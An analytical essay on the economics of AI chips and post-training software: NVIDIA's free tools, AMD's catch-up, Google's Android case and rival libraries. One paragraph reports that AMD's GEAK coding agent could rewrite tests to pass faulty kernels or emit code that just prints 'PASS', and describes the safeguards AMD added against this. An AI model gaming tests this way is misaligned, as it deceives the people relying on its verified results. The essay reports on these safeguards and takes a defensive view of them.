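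Cost comparisons depend heavily on the test. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) found that AMD's MI355X produced up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as NVIDIA's B200, on machines from a cloud company that specialises in AMD chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, which replayed real sessions of AI agents writing code, found a smaller difference. Until 21 August 2026, the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar when the B200 used the free inference engine vLLM, but trailed it when the B200 used SGLang, another free engine. Engineers at NVIDIA and the company Inferact then improved vLLM, and the B200 moved ahead with that engine too.

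In that case, better software changed the ranking within a week while both chips stayed the same. AMD can catch up in the same way, but it has to keep doing so. AMD's own engine, ATOM, completes requests faster than the B200 running vLLM, but SemiAnalysis reports that most AI labs do not want to use ATOM in production, so a typical customer would not see that gain.

These 2026 comparisons all measure how fast the chips run finished models. That matters for post-training because generating answers took up most of each step in NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner tests. But faster generation doesn't speed up the rest of the step, and there is less evidence on training. AMD reports that it fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 3.5 times faster on the MI355X than on the MI300X a little over a year earlier. AMD changed the chip, the software and the number format between the two tests, so the figure does not show how much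 ROCm improved. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the Instinct MI355X* makes the same objection to AMD's figures for running models.

### AI agents and the cost of moving

AI agents have begun to do much of the work that made leaving CUDA expensive. At Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels needed for AMD's MI355X and cut the time to get started on the chip from as much as 12 months to about three days. In *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, Downing (2026) says the three-day figure covers only prompt processing for one model, which is part of what a company needs to run it. Post-training would also require kernels for updating the model.

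If an agent cut the work in the earlier example from five engineer-years to one, the move would cost $300,000, which the smaller firm would recover in less than four months. So far, though, most of the evidence comes from very large buyers. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* describes Anthropic's deal for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and OpenAI's for 6 gigawatts. Companies buying at that scale would have had good reason to pay for the move even without agents.

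Checking the agents' kernels takes a surprising share of the effort. AMD has an agent called GEAK that writes and tunes kernels. Its developers had to add a mode that discards the agent's changes to the test files, so that the agent can't rewrite a test to pass a faulty kernel. Another AMD tool looks for code that simply prints "PASS". Agents also need chips to run their tests on, and Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's programmers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that NVIDIA's have. NVIDIA can use agents too, but they probably help AMD more because it has more missing software to write. Even so, they will not necessarily close the gap.

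### How Google kept control of Android

Google could not rely on a restrictive software licence, because Android's code is open. However, most phone buyers also want an app store, and Google's Play Store is not part of the open code. Manufacturers need a separate licence for it, and Google used that licence to set conditions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three types of agreement:

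| Agreement | What the manufacturer received | What it had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | A licence for the Play Store | Pre-installing Google Search and the Chrome browser |
| Anti-fragmentation | The licences needed to pre-install Google Search and the Play Store | Selling no devices with versions of Android that Google had not approved |
| Revenue sharing | Part of Google's advertising revenue | Pre-installing no rival search service on an agreed range of devices |

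Google also offered revenue-sharing agreements to mobile network operators.

The anti-fragmentation agreements had the widest effect. If a manufacturer sold twenty ordinary Android models and added one that ran a modified version, perhaps with a different search engine, it would have risked losing the Play Store on the other twenty. Anyone could legally write a rival version of Android, but they would have struggled to find an established manufacturer to sell phones running it.

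Some common rules are useful, since developers do not want to test an app on dozens of incompatible systems. Compatibility rules could apply to each phone separately, but Google's agreements also covered phones on which the manufacturer did not want Google's apps.

The rules on pre-installation were less strict, because users could still download another browser or search engine. But the European courts accepted that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones. They also found that Google had not shown that quality and user preference alone explained why people used its apps.

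Google also moved useful functions out of the open code. From 2012 it put many features that apps rely on, including location and push notifications, into Google Play Services, a closed package that it licenses alongside the Play Store. An app that uses them may not work properly on a phone with only the open version of Android. Amazon, which sells tablets with a modified version, had to build an app store and replacements for some of Google's services. Huawei faced a similar problem in 2019, when US trade restrictions stopped Google from licensing its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open code, but its new phones outside China came without the apps most buyers expected.

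### The European case

The European Commission opened its investigation in April 2015. In July 2018 it found that Google had abused its dominant position, and it fined the company about €4.34 billion. The Commission treated the three types of agreement as parts of a single strategy to protect Google's search engine and the advertising revenue from it.

Google challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, which upheld most of it in September 2022. The judges rejected the Commission's findings on the revenue-sharing agreements that covered an agreed range of devices and reduced the fine by about 5%, to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice rejected all six of Google's arguments and dismissed its final appeal on 2 July 2026, as PPC Land's *Google loses 4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal* reports.

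The final judgment also settled that the Commission only had to prove, in this case, that the agreements were liable to restrict competition and make it harder for new rivals to enter the market. It did not always have to work out what would have happened without the agreements, or show that they could drive out a rival as efficient as Google.

The Commission objected to the conditions Google attached to its apps, not to its giving Android away. A similar case would be harder to bring over a free library with no such conditions, though competition authorities have made inquiries into NVIDIA on other grounds. The dependence would also be harder to remedy. A court can strike down a contract, but developers who rely on CUDA would still have to replace their kernels. Most of them became dependent by writing useful software, without promising NVIDIA that they would avoid its rivals.

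### What changed when PyTorch got a foundation

Meta gave up much more control over PyTorch than NVIDIA did over CUDA or Google did over Android. PyTorch's users and contributors became less dependent on Meta after a foundation took over the framework in 2022.

They did not become independent of NVIDIA. Code written in PyTorch can run on several companies' chips, but only as well as each company's libraries allow. In July 2026 PyTorch gained basic support for AMD's newest chip, the MI455X. Shan and colleagues found that this support depended on an unreleased version of ROCm, and that the project had no automated tests on the chip. Attention, the calculation that language models use to relate tokens to each other, was available only as a preview, and some other important calculations did not work. The foundation could accept AMD's code, but AMD still had to write and test it.

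Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, is a similar example. Google created it and handed it to a foundation in 2015. AMD is a founding partner of llm-d, which uses Kubernetes to run language models, yet in July 2026 llm-d's nightly tests covered NVIDIA's network card and not AMD's. Shan and colleagues blame AMD for giving its engineers too few machines for testing. Neutral governance can stop a platform's owner from shutting out rivals, but the company that spends the most on engineering may still have the version that works best.

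### What carries over to post-training tools

Post-training libraries can create some of the same dependence that CUDA does. A team that uses one for two years will accumulate scoring programs, settings and habits that suit it, and students who learn it may bring it to their future employers. The library's maker can also keep tuning it for one brand of chip.

Open licences let rivals adapt NVIDIA's software to their own chips, which CUDA's licence does not. For example, AMD maintained a modified copy, called RIXL, of NVIDIA's NIXL library, which moves data between GPUs when a model runs across several servers. In 2025 NVIDIA refused to help AMD adapt to changes in a different communication library, but in June 2026 it accepted AMD's additions to NIXL after AMD's engineers showed that they would not affect NVIDIA's chips. AMD's support is turned off by default. If NVIDIA had refused the additions,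 AMD could have kept its own copy. AMD could also maintain a modified copy of NeMo RL, though it would still need good ROCm replacements for the CUDA software underneath. It already publishes its own training software, called Primus, with instructions for training DeepSeek's V4-Flash model on the MI355X.

A finished model is easier to move than the software that trained it, because a developer can copy its weights to another company's machines. Signal65 and SemiAnalysis ran the same open-weight models on AMD's and NVIDIA's chips. A developer could post-train a model on rented NVIDIA GPUs and then serve it on AMD's. If a popular model costs more to run than to post-train, a free training library ties only the smaller part of the developer's spending to one vendor.

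Moving the weights to another company's chips can cause problems. Many developers now compress weights into NVFP4, a four-bit format that NVIDIA introduced. AMD's MI355X uses a different four-bit format, so a developer would have to convert the weights or run them less efficiently. The newer MI455X can handle NVFP4 directly. The GSM8K failures are more serious, because a bug in AMD's software made the same weights give much worse answers. A bug like that could also change which requests a model refuses, so a developer who tested refusals on one company's chips should test them again after moving, even without retraining the model.

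Post-training tools also have no equivalent of the Play Store. Google could set terms for phone makers because phone buyers expected its store. Chatbot users do not know or care which library the developer used, and the developer can publish the model or build it into a product without the library maker's permission. Microsoft or NVIDIA could stop updating a free library, but neither could use it to make a hospital install a particular guard model.

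A hosted service could give its owner that power. Suppose a cloud company lets developers fine-tune its closed models but not download the results, and also runs the marketplace where business customers look for AI products. A developer who left would lose the model and the customers, much as a phone maker that broke Google's terms risked losing the Play Store. The cloud company could then require every developer to use its guard model or keep its refusal training. This might prevent some of the harm that free tools make possible, but it would let one company decide what thousands of other firms' models may do.

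## How NVIDIA's free tools lead to sales of its chips

Most of NVIDIA's post-training tools are open, so a developer who dislikes its terms can copy the code and leave. NVIDIA still profits if the tools lead developers to use more of its chips. They might train models they would never have attempted otherwise, or choose NVIDIA's chips over a rival's.

Suppose a small team at an insurance company wants a model that checks claims against policies. It starts with one of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models and a Nemotron dataset. It then builds practice tasks in NeMo Gym, trains the model with NeMo RL and deploys it with NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models.

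| Step | What is open | How much it depends on NVIDIA's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron model | Weights, training recipes and much of the data | A little: it runs on other chips, but NVIDIA designs it around its own |
| Nemotron dataset | The data | Not at all |
| NeMo Gym | The code | Hardly at all |
| NeMo RL | The code for both of its training paths | Somewhat on one path, heavily on the other |
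| NIM | Some components, but not the package | Completely |

### From a download to a GPU bill

The team might choose Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA released in December 2025. The model has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion of them for each token, so running it takes little compute. The team could run it on AMD's chips, but NVIDIA makes many of its design choices with its own hardware in mind. It pretrained the larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra, with four-bit numbers because its GPUs process them very quickly. Its engineers also try to have compressed versions, and fast support in the main inference engines, ready on release day.

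A dataset is only text, so a team can train on it with any company's chips. Releasing one can therefore help NVIDIA sell chips only by getting more people to train models, some of whom will use a rival's chips. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, said in his Interconnects interview with NVIDIA's Bryan Catanzaro that NVIDIA is one of the few outside sources his team checks when it revises its post-training recipe.

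Developers use NeMo Gym to build the environments in which a model practises. An environment sets a task, may let the model use tools such as a database search, and scores the result. The insurance team could give the model old claims and award a score of 1 when its decision matches an experienced adjuster's. NeMo Gym runs on ordinary processors and works with other companies' training libraries, so the team could keep most of this work if it later stopped using NVIDIA's products.

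NIM is the most restrictive part. It packages a model with an inference engine and settings tuned for particular NVIDIA GPUs, so a developer can start the model with a few commands. It runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and companies need a paid licence to use it in production. A team can use a free inference engine such as vLLM instead, but would have to do more of the set-up itself.

NVIDIA earns nothing from a team that downloads its free tools until that team needs processors. The team will probably rent them from a cloud company that has already paid NVIDIA, so the team's choice of processors affects the cloud company's next order.

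### The two training paths in NeMo RL

NeMo RL has two ways of updating a model. The first release had only one, a PyTorch path that splits the model across GPUs with PyTorch's own tools. This path works directly with Hugging Face's software and suits quick experiments. Because PyTorch also runs on other companies' chips, this path is the easier of the two to move to them.

NVIDIA found that the PyTorch path became far too slow as models approached hundreds of billions of parameters. To update a model, the software needs the intermediate results from each layer. When these don't fit in memory, it discards some and recomputes them later, which slows training. The PyTorch path also lacked NVIDIA's optimised CUDA kernels.

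Version 0.3 of NeMo RL added support for Megatron-Core, NVIDIA's library for training very large models, which has optimised kernels and more ways of dividing the work. In a test on 64 GPUs, it divided the layers of Llama 3.1 70B into four stages and the calculations within each layer among four GPUs. Each copy of the model therefore took up 16 GPUs, and the test ran four copies. Developers can switch to Megatron-Core by adding a section to the settings file, and NeMo RL handles most of the complicated tuning.

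NVIDIA timed both paths using GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same question:

| Model and path | GPUs | Seconds per step | Updating the model | Generating answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PyTorch | 8 | 122 | 38 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Megatron-Core | 8 | 112 | 28 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, PyTorch | 64 | 230 | 97 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Megatron-Core | 64 | 147 | 28 | 84 |

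Megatron-Core shortened each step by 8% for the small model and 36% for the large one. Almost all of the gain came from the parts of the step that use the training software, since generating answers took about the same time on both paths. Teams with small models lose little speed by using the portable path, but teams with large models, which need far more chips, have a strong reason to use NVIDIA's path.

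Some of the 83-second difference for the large model may come from how NVIDIA grouped answers and not from the kernels. On the Megatron-Core path, NVIDIA packed several short answers into each training sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. The PyTorch path ran out of memory with packing, so NVIDIA grouped answers differently there. NVIDIA also tried two Qwen3 models, but the PyTorch path failed on both because of a known bug. These results are from an early version, and later versions may have narrowed the gap.

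These figures still give a rough idea of the obstacle facing a rival. If another company's GPU ran the PyTorch path exactly as fast as NVIDIA's, training the 70B model on it would take 230 seconds for work that takes 147 seconds on NVIDIA's GPU with Megatron-Core. The rival would have to charge 36% less per hour to match the cost of training on NVIDIA's GPU. For the 8B model, an 8% discount would be enough. The rival could also write its own training software, as AMD has done with Primus.

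NVIDIA released the more portable path first, which suggests that shutting out rivals was not its main aim. But that path also made NeMo RL easier for Hugging Face users to try, and some of them would later need the faster path.

### NVIDIA's own reasons

Catanzaro, one of the vice-presidents leading Nemotron, told Interconnects in January 2026 that NVIDIA builds the models to learn what chips to design, and because it has more opportunity to sell chips when more people use AI.

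NVIDIA's chips are fast because they specialise in a few kinds of calculation, so the company has to decide which ones will matter. For example, it needs to know how few bits a model can use for each number, and how models will divide work among "experts", which affects how much data the GPUs must exchange. NVIDIA cannot learn all this by asking its customers, because companies such as Meta spend a lot of money to find the answers and keep many of them secret. NVIDIA can also build features that few people use. Since the Ampere generation, its GPUs have had hardware to speed up sparse networks, in which many of the values are zero, but Catanzaro thinks developers don't use it enough.

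That is a good reason to train models, but NVIDIA could learn the same things and keep the models private. The case for releasing them depends on market growth. Catanzaro pointed out that many AI organisations depend on a model for their income, while NVIDIA sells computing systems. He said this lets NVIDIA publish data and techniques that others would protect. He called Nemotron a "business decision" and said charity was not the reason for it.

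Lambert suggested that NVIDIA also benefits when researchers work on its GPUs instead of AMD's. Catanzaro replied that "we're not thinking about how to prevent competition" and that he would welcome more of it. He may well mean this, though an executive of a dominant company would have reason to say it anyway. NVIDIA can also take business from rivals by making its chips the easiest to use, even if it isn't trying to exclude them.

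NVIDIA's warnings to investors are better evidence that it cares where open models run. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in NVIDIA's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, says that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy them on competitors' platforms. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to April, repeats the warning. Companies list many remote risks in such documents, but NVIDIA could reduce this one by making open models run best on its own chips.

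Competition also helped motivate Megatron, the larger project that includes Megatron-Core. Catanzaro recalls that when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, some companies claimed that people could build such models only on non-NVIDIA hardware. He started Megatron to prove them wrong, and NVIDIA first released it publicly in 2019. It was a demonstration, and he didn't think about making it easy for others to use.

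People used Megatron anyway and complained about it. Four NVIDIA teams now share the engineering work, and Lambert hears founders of new language-model companies tell each other to "just use Megatron". Catanzaro still considers Hugging Face's libraries much easier to use. He admits that some of NVIDIA's software is so cumbersome that people give up before they get the full speed of the hardware. NeMo RL removes some of that difficulty by handling Megatron-Core's settings for the user.

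### Who buys the chips

NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of this, or 93%. The company's gross margin was about 75%.

More than half of NVIDIA's data center revenue comes from "hyperscalers", the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. They spent $60.1 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips and have the engineers to write their own training software, so a free library is unlikely to stop them from replacing NVIDIA's chips in their internal work.

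The free tools could matter more to the hyperscalers' cloud customers. If the insurance team has built its training around Megatron-Core, it will ask its cloud company for NVIDIA's GPUs, even when that company's own chips are cheaper. The cloud company then has to keep buying from NVIDIA or risk losing the customer. This is probably the main way free tools affect the hyperscalers' orders, but NVIDIA's accounts don't show how large the effect is.

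The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, which spent almost three times as much as a year earlier. Many of these buyers cannot write their own training software, so ready-made tools should help them most. But their growth doesn't show that the tools increase sales, because spending on AI has risen almost everywhere. Since the quarter to April, the hyperscalers' spending has grown by 59%, compared with 27% for these buyers.

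NVIDIA also depends on a small number of direct customers. In the quarter to April, three of them provided 54% of its revenue (21%, 17% and 16%), compared with 34% from the three largest in fiscal 2025. NVIDIA doesn't name them, and they may not be cloud companies, because server makers and distributors also buy directly. NVIDIA says some of the companies that buy through these intermediaries also each account for 10% or more of its revenue.

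NVIDIA has so few large buyers that it has a good reason to want many smaller ones. Unlike an insurance company renting 64 GPUs, a company that buys $40 billion worth of chips a year can bargain over the price and afford to develop a replacement.

NVIDIA also invests in companies that are likely to use its chips. In fiscal 2026 it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, and in the following quarter it invested another $18.6 billion. Some of the money went to companies that make AI models. Unlike a free library, an investment gives NVIDIA a share of the company's profits, but NVIDIA can also lose the money it invested.

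### What the $26 billion figure means

Catanzaro estimated that about 500 people at NVIDIA were working nearly full-time on Nemotron in January 2026, and about 2,000 were invited to its all-hands meeting that month. A good fraction of the 500 worked on systems software such as Megatron, which NVIDIA would need in some form anyway. NVIDIA doesn't report Nemotron's cost separately.

According to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, NVIDIA plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years, partly to keep developers on its hardware. The article attributes the figure to an NVIDIA filing and to executives' interviews with WIRED.

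The filing is weak support for this. The $26 billion appears to be the total that NVIDIA had agreed to pay cloud companies for computing power, both for its own research and for DGX Cloud, its service for offering computing to others. By April 2026 these commitments had grown to $30 billion, with payments continuing into fiscal 2032 and beyond. In that passage, NVIDIA stated only that it would use the computing "primarily" for research and development and might reduce or end the arrangements. It did not mention open models. Its research also covers graphics, robots and self-driving cars, so open models would receive only part of the computing. The executives may still have confirmed a real $26 billion plan to WIRED.

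Even the full amount would be easy for NVIDIA to justify. Spread evenly over five years, $26 billion is $5.2 billion a year, or 28% of what NVIDIA spent on research and development in fiscal 2026. At its October profit margin, NVIDIA would need about $7 billion of extra sales a year to recover that cost, or 1.5% of its annual revenue at the October rate. If Nemotron costs $1 billion a year instead, extra sales equal to 0.3% of revenue would be enough.

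The effect of free tools is hard to find in NVIDIA's accounts. The company's revenue doubled in a year, and nobody could pick out a 1% increase caused by better training software.

### NVIDIA's campaign for open models

NVIDIA also argues publicly for open weights. Its founder, Jensen Huang, coauthored an open letter about them in July 2026, with support from leaders across the industry. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) summarised the argument that open weights give more people access to AI and spread leadership in it among many companies, institutions and communities. He added that open models help AI advance safely, but gave no evidence for this.

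The argument may be right, but it also suits NVIDIA. The company would be better off selling to thousands of organisations that run their own models than to a few very powerful closed laboratories that run all the important ones, because it would have many more buyers and few of them could design a chip.

In his post, Huang announced that NVIDIA had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face's site to share over 3 million models. The site is the closest thing open models have to an app store, although developers can publish their weights elsewhere. Hugging Face also makes the post-training library TRL. Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to support other companies' chips and that nobody would need NVIDIA chips to use it.

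The deal has not gone through. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. NVIDIA could gain a lot without breaking Huang's promise. As long as it sells most AI chips, it will receive most of the benefit when a neutral site attracts more developers. The promise would become more expensive to keep if AMD or Google won a large share of the chip market.

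NVIDIA has also recruited outside organisations to its Nemotron Coalition, whose members contribute data and expertise to help build its models. Several cybersecurity partners have recently joined. The coalition could make up for a weakness that Catanzaro described. OpenAI can learn from ChatGPT's enormous number of users, but NVIDIA has no comparable service and doesn't plan to build one. Its partners can tell it what goes wrong when they use a model in their own field. In return, they get a model that suits their work better without paying to pretrain it.

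On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in the next generation, for release in early 2027. The company says it will generate tokens five times faster, but outsiders cannot check this until they have the model. Huang had already stepped down as chief executive, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, was running the company temporarily. NVIDIA must have planned most of the announcement while Huang was still in charge, so it is only slight evidence that the programme will continue without him.

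NVIDIA promotes models that need less computing power, which could reduce demand for its chips. If a model does five times as much work on the same GPU, customers will need more GPUs only if they give it more than five times as much to do. That could happen, because cheaper AI makes new uses worthwhile. NVIDIA also has little choice, since other developers release efficient models too. If it designs the most efficient ones around its own hardware, it can at least encourage people to run them on its GPUs.

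### How well NVIDIA fits the predictions

If NVIDIA gives tools away to sell chips, it should lose little income by doing so. This appears to be the case, since it earns nearly all of its money from hardware and charges for NIM, the software that businesses are most likely to pay for. NVIDIA sometimes mentions its free models and hardware in the same announcement. In its August 2026 results, it reported a partnership to build national AI infrastructure in Japan and added that leading Japanese companies were building specialised models with Nemotron. The free models also compete with models made by NVIDIA's customers and by companies in which it has invested, a drawback that the simple theory leaves out. So far this competition has not visibly hurt NVIDIA's sales.

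If the free tools are meant to sell chips, they should also work best on NVIDIA's. Megatron-Core does, but the datasets and NeMo Gym do not. In general, the tools that run more on the GPU depend more on NVIDIA. This is only weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, as it would be for any company that tunes a library for its own chips. The portable datasets make more sense as a way to enlarge the whole market, which benefits NVIDIA most because it sells the most chips.

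A company with a large market share should spend more on free tools than its smaller rivals. Huang says NVIDIA contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else, with over 500 models and 250 datasets. This is consistent with the prediction, but the number of releases doesn't measure spending, and we can't tell from one company how spending varies with market share.

Nobody can yet tell whether NVIDIA would stop supporting the tools if they no longer helped its sales, because its sales are still growing quickly, but the timing of its investment is a clue. NVIDIA greatly expanded Nemotron in 2025, when Lambert thought Meta's commitment to open models was fading. Catanzaro similarly said that NVIDIA expanded it because closed models were doing well while open development needed more energy. A company that benefits from free models would likely invest more in them when another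 supplier pulls back.

By the same reasoning, NVIDIA might spend less if other developers released plenty of good open models that ran well on its GPUs. If it kept spending as much, the better explanation would be Catanzaro's other reason, that NVIDIA has to train models to know what chips to build.

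## What Microsoft, Google, Huawei and others gain from their tools

NVIDIA sells most of the world's AI chips, so almost any growth in training helps it. The other firms with post-training tools sell fewer chips or none, so their gain depends on whether the free software leads people to something the firms sell.

| Firm | What it sells | Post-training tool | How the tool could lead to a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
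| Google | Cloud computing, including its own TPU chips | Tunix, a free library | Google tunes it for TPUs, which customers rent |
| Huawei | Ascend AI chips | MindSpeed RL, a free library | It runs on Ascend chips |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | Free support for other firms' libraries, such as verl | Developers can change chips without changing library |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud computing | DeepSpeed-Chat, a free library from 2023 | Customers can rent the GPUs from Azure |
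| Amazon | Cloud computing, including its own chips | Services for customising models | Amazon charges for the services |
| ByteDance | Advertising and cloud computing | verl, a free library | Only loosely, through its cloud |
| Hugging Face | Storage, computing and subscriptions on its model-sharing site | TRL, a free library | It loads models from the site and uploads them to it |
| Meta | Advertising | torchtune and torchforge, free libraries | Not directly |
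| Thinking Machines | Training on its own machines | Tinker, a paid service with free example code | The example code calls the paid service |

### Google and Huawei write for their own chips

Google rents out TPUs, its specialised chips for AI calculations, through its cloud. *Introducing Tunix* (Kilaru and Bao, 2025) presented Tunix as filling a gap for developers who use JAX, Google's free framework for numerical computing. The library covers supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO, and its makers describe it as "built for performance on TPUs". Google tells cloud customers that combining Tunix with MaxText, its free software for training language models, gives the best post-training performance. MaxText also works on GPUs, so a customer could switch from TPUs, but moving to most other post-training libraries would require different code because they use PyTorch.

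When Kilaru and Bao used Tunix to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems, the model's share of correct answers rose from about 52% to about 58%. The GRPO code evidently works, but the test did not compare speed or cost, which a customer choosing between TPUs and GPUs would also need to know. Two of the three early users Google quotes praise the library's connection to TPUs, and one of them, the technical chief of the start-up Precur AI, called it a significant advantage. Google picked these users, and people who already like TPUs are the most likely to try Tunix, so it may do more to keep TPU customers than to win new ones.

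Huawei has been unusually open about its motive. In *MindSpeed RL*, Feng, Pan and colleagues (2025), who work at Huawei, write that they released the library and ran their tests to "demonstrate the powerful performance and reliability of Ascend". The Decoder cites reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed, partly because the software tools were immature, so the company had reason to show that the chips work well.

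MindSpeed RL addresses a data-transfer bottleneck that grows with the size of a training run. In reinforcement learning, separate programs score each answer, compare it with the reference model, and use it to update the weights. Many systems keep all the answers in one central store. With 256 questions, eight answers to each and a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, less than a gigabyte passes through the store in each round. With 8,192 questions, 64 answers to each and a limit of about 64,000 tokens, this rises to roughly 3,100 gigabytes. A connection that carries one gigabyte a second would need 52 minutes to move that much data, while expensive chips sat idle.

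Feng and colleagues divide the store among the servers. With 16 servers, each handles about 190 gigabytes, and the transfer takes a little over three minutes if they all send at once. Feng and colleagues also move the training copy of the weights into the servers' ordinary memory while the model generates answers. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the usual method wastes more than 60 gigabytes of chip memory during generation.

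Huawei's library processed 1.42 to 3.97 times as much data as the systems Huawei compared it with, on models as large as DeepSeek-R1. Huawei ran all the experiments on a cluster of 384 Ascend chips, so the figures are weak evidence of whether NVIDIA's chips would have been faster. That comparison matters less to a Chinese company that cannot count on buying NVIDIA's best chips and needs to know whether Ascend can do the job at all.

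Any rival could copy both techniques. Huawei's advantage comes from the underlying layers: its own training engine and a version of the vLLM inference engine for Ascend. MindSpeed RL resembles NeMo RL in this respect. NeMo RL has an open licence, but it needs NVIDIA's kernels to run at its fastest.

### Why AMD adapts a library it does not own

AMD publishes some training software of its own and also adapts libraries that developers already use. AMD's *verl on ROCm documentation* (2026) explains how to run verl, the reinforcement learning library that ByteDance started, on Instinct GPUs. ByteDance's *AMD (ROCm) Tutorial* (2026) is in verl's own documentation, alongside a tutorial for Huawei's chips.

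The main difficulty with funding a neutral library is that rivals collect much of the benefit. A firm avoids this by adapting a shared library to its own hardware. Because verl already runs on NVIDIA's GPUs, the code that makes it run on AMD's GPUs helps sell only AMD's, and AMD keeps nearly all of the gain even with a small market share.

Adapting an existing library is also cheaper than building one. Suppose AMD needs 20 engineers to build and maintain its own library, but only five to adapt verl. At $300,000 each, that is $6 million a year against $1.5 million. Suppose too that 100 teams using verl would move to AMD's GPUs if their code still worked, and that each would bring AMD $100,000 of profit a year. Adapting verl would then earn AMD $8.5 million a year after engineering costs. A new library might run faster, but every team would have to learn it and rewrite its scoring programs.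 If that deterred half of them, AMD would lose $1 million a year, because the remaining teams would bring in only $5 million.

The drawback is that AMD does not control verl, so others could change something its code relies on and leave AMD to repair it. Chip makers faced the same risk with PyTorch, and became more willing to work on it once Meta had given up control. ByteDance's *verl 0.8.0* (2026) describes the library as maintained by its community, which should be somewhat reassuring, though the documentation still carries ByteDance's copyright.

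Shared libraries also contain many assumptions about NVIDIA's hardware. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compared 16 open libraries that run generation and training at the same time. Eleven of them can send new weights to the inference engine with NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. A rival has to supply a good substitute for each such part. AMD can do this because its GPUs work much like NVIDIA's. TPUs differ more and have their own software, so Google had less to gain from adapting a library written for GPUs.

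Huawei's customers can use either its own library, MindSpeed RL, or verl. verl's release notes include a recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero-style training on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a team that already knows verl doesn't need to learn MindSpeed RL. A challenger can use its own library to show how well its chips can perform, and adapting an existing library makes it easier for that library's users to try the chips.

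### Cloud companies and the cost of a training run

Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few outsiders had the software to train a model with human feedback. It advertised the library with Azure prices, saying a customer could use one server with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs to train a 13-billion-parameter model in nine hours for under $300, or a 30-billion-parameter model in 18 hours for under $600. Both prices are about $4 per GPU-hour.

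Those times covered only the reinforcement learning stage, not supervised fine-tuning or reward model training. They were based on one pass through 135 million tokens, half of them prompts and half answers, with each answer only 256 tokens long. Reasoning models generate much longer answers. Hugging Face estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model would need 3.7 hours on one H100, a newer GPU, to generate 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each for a single training step.

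This change has made free training software more valuable to cloud companies. In 2023 a customer spent a few hundred dollars to complete Microsoft's example, while one who trains a reasoning model with a free library today may rent dozens of GPUs for weeks.

However, DeepSpeed-Chat was not tied to Azure. A customer could run the same code on Amazon's GPUs, and Microsoft would earn nothing, so the prices worked more as an advertisement than a restriction. Microsoft also used DeepSpeed, the underlying training engine, for its own large models, so it would have written much of the code anyway. In 2025 it handed DeepSpeed to the Linux Foundation. The chat library's popularity has faded, but five of the nine tools compared in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) still support DeepSpeed for training large models.

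Amazon mostly sells finished services instead of releasing free tools, so it earns revenue from post-training directly. Customers can adapt models through Bedrock, its service for using models without managing servers, or through SageMaker AI, which gives them more control over training. In December 2025 Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock and introduced Nova Forge, which lets customers mix their own data into earlier stages of training Amazon's Nova models.

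A cloud company also benefits from what other firms give away. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists Amazon's SageMaker, Google's cloud and Microsoft's cloud as places to download the new model. Meta paid for the training, and all three clouds can rent out the machines that customers need to run and adapt the model. When other companies supply free models and libraries, a cloud company has less reason to fund its own. But CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has acquired an open library called ART, one of the more popular in Hugging Face's survey.

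### ByteDance and the most popular library

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sells no AI chips to outsiders, but its library verl had the most GitHub stars of the 16 libraries in the survey. In March 2026, verl had 19,673 stars, Google's Tunix had 2,175 and NVIDIA's NeMo RL had 1,383.

verl is short for Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning, and Volcano Engine is ByteDance's paid cloud service. The connection between the two is weak, because verl runs on anyone's machines and most of its users outside China are unlikely to rent from Volcano Engine.

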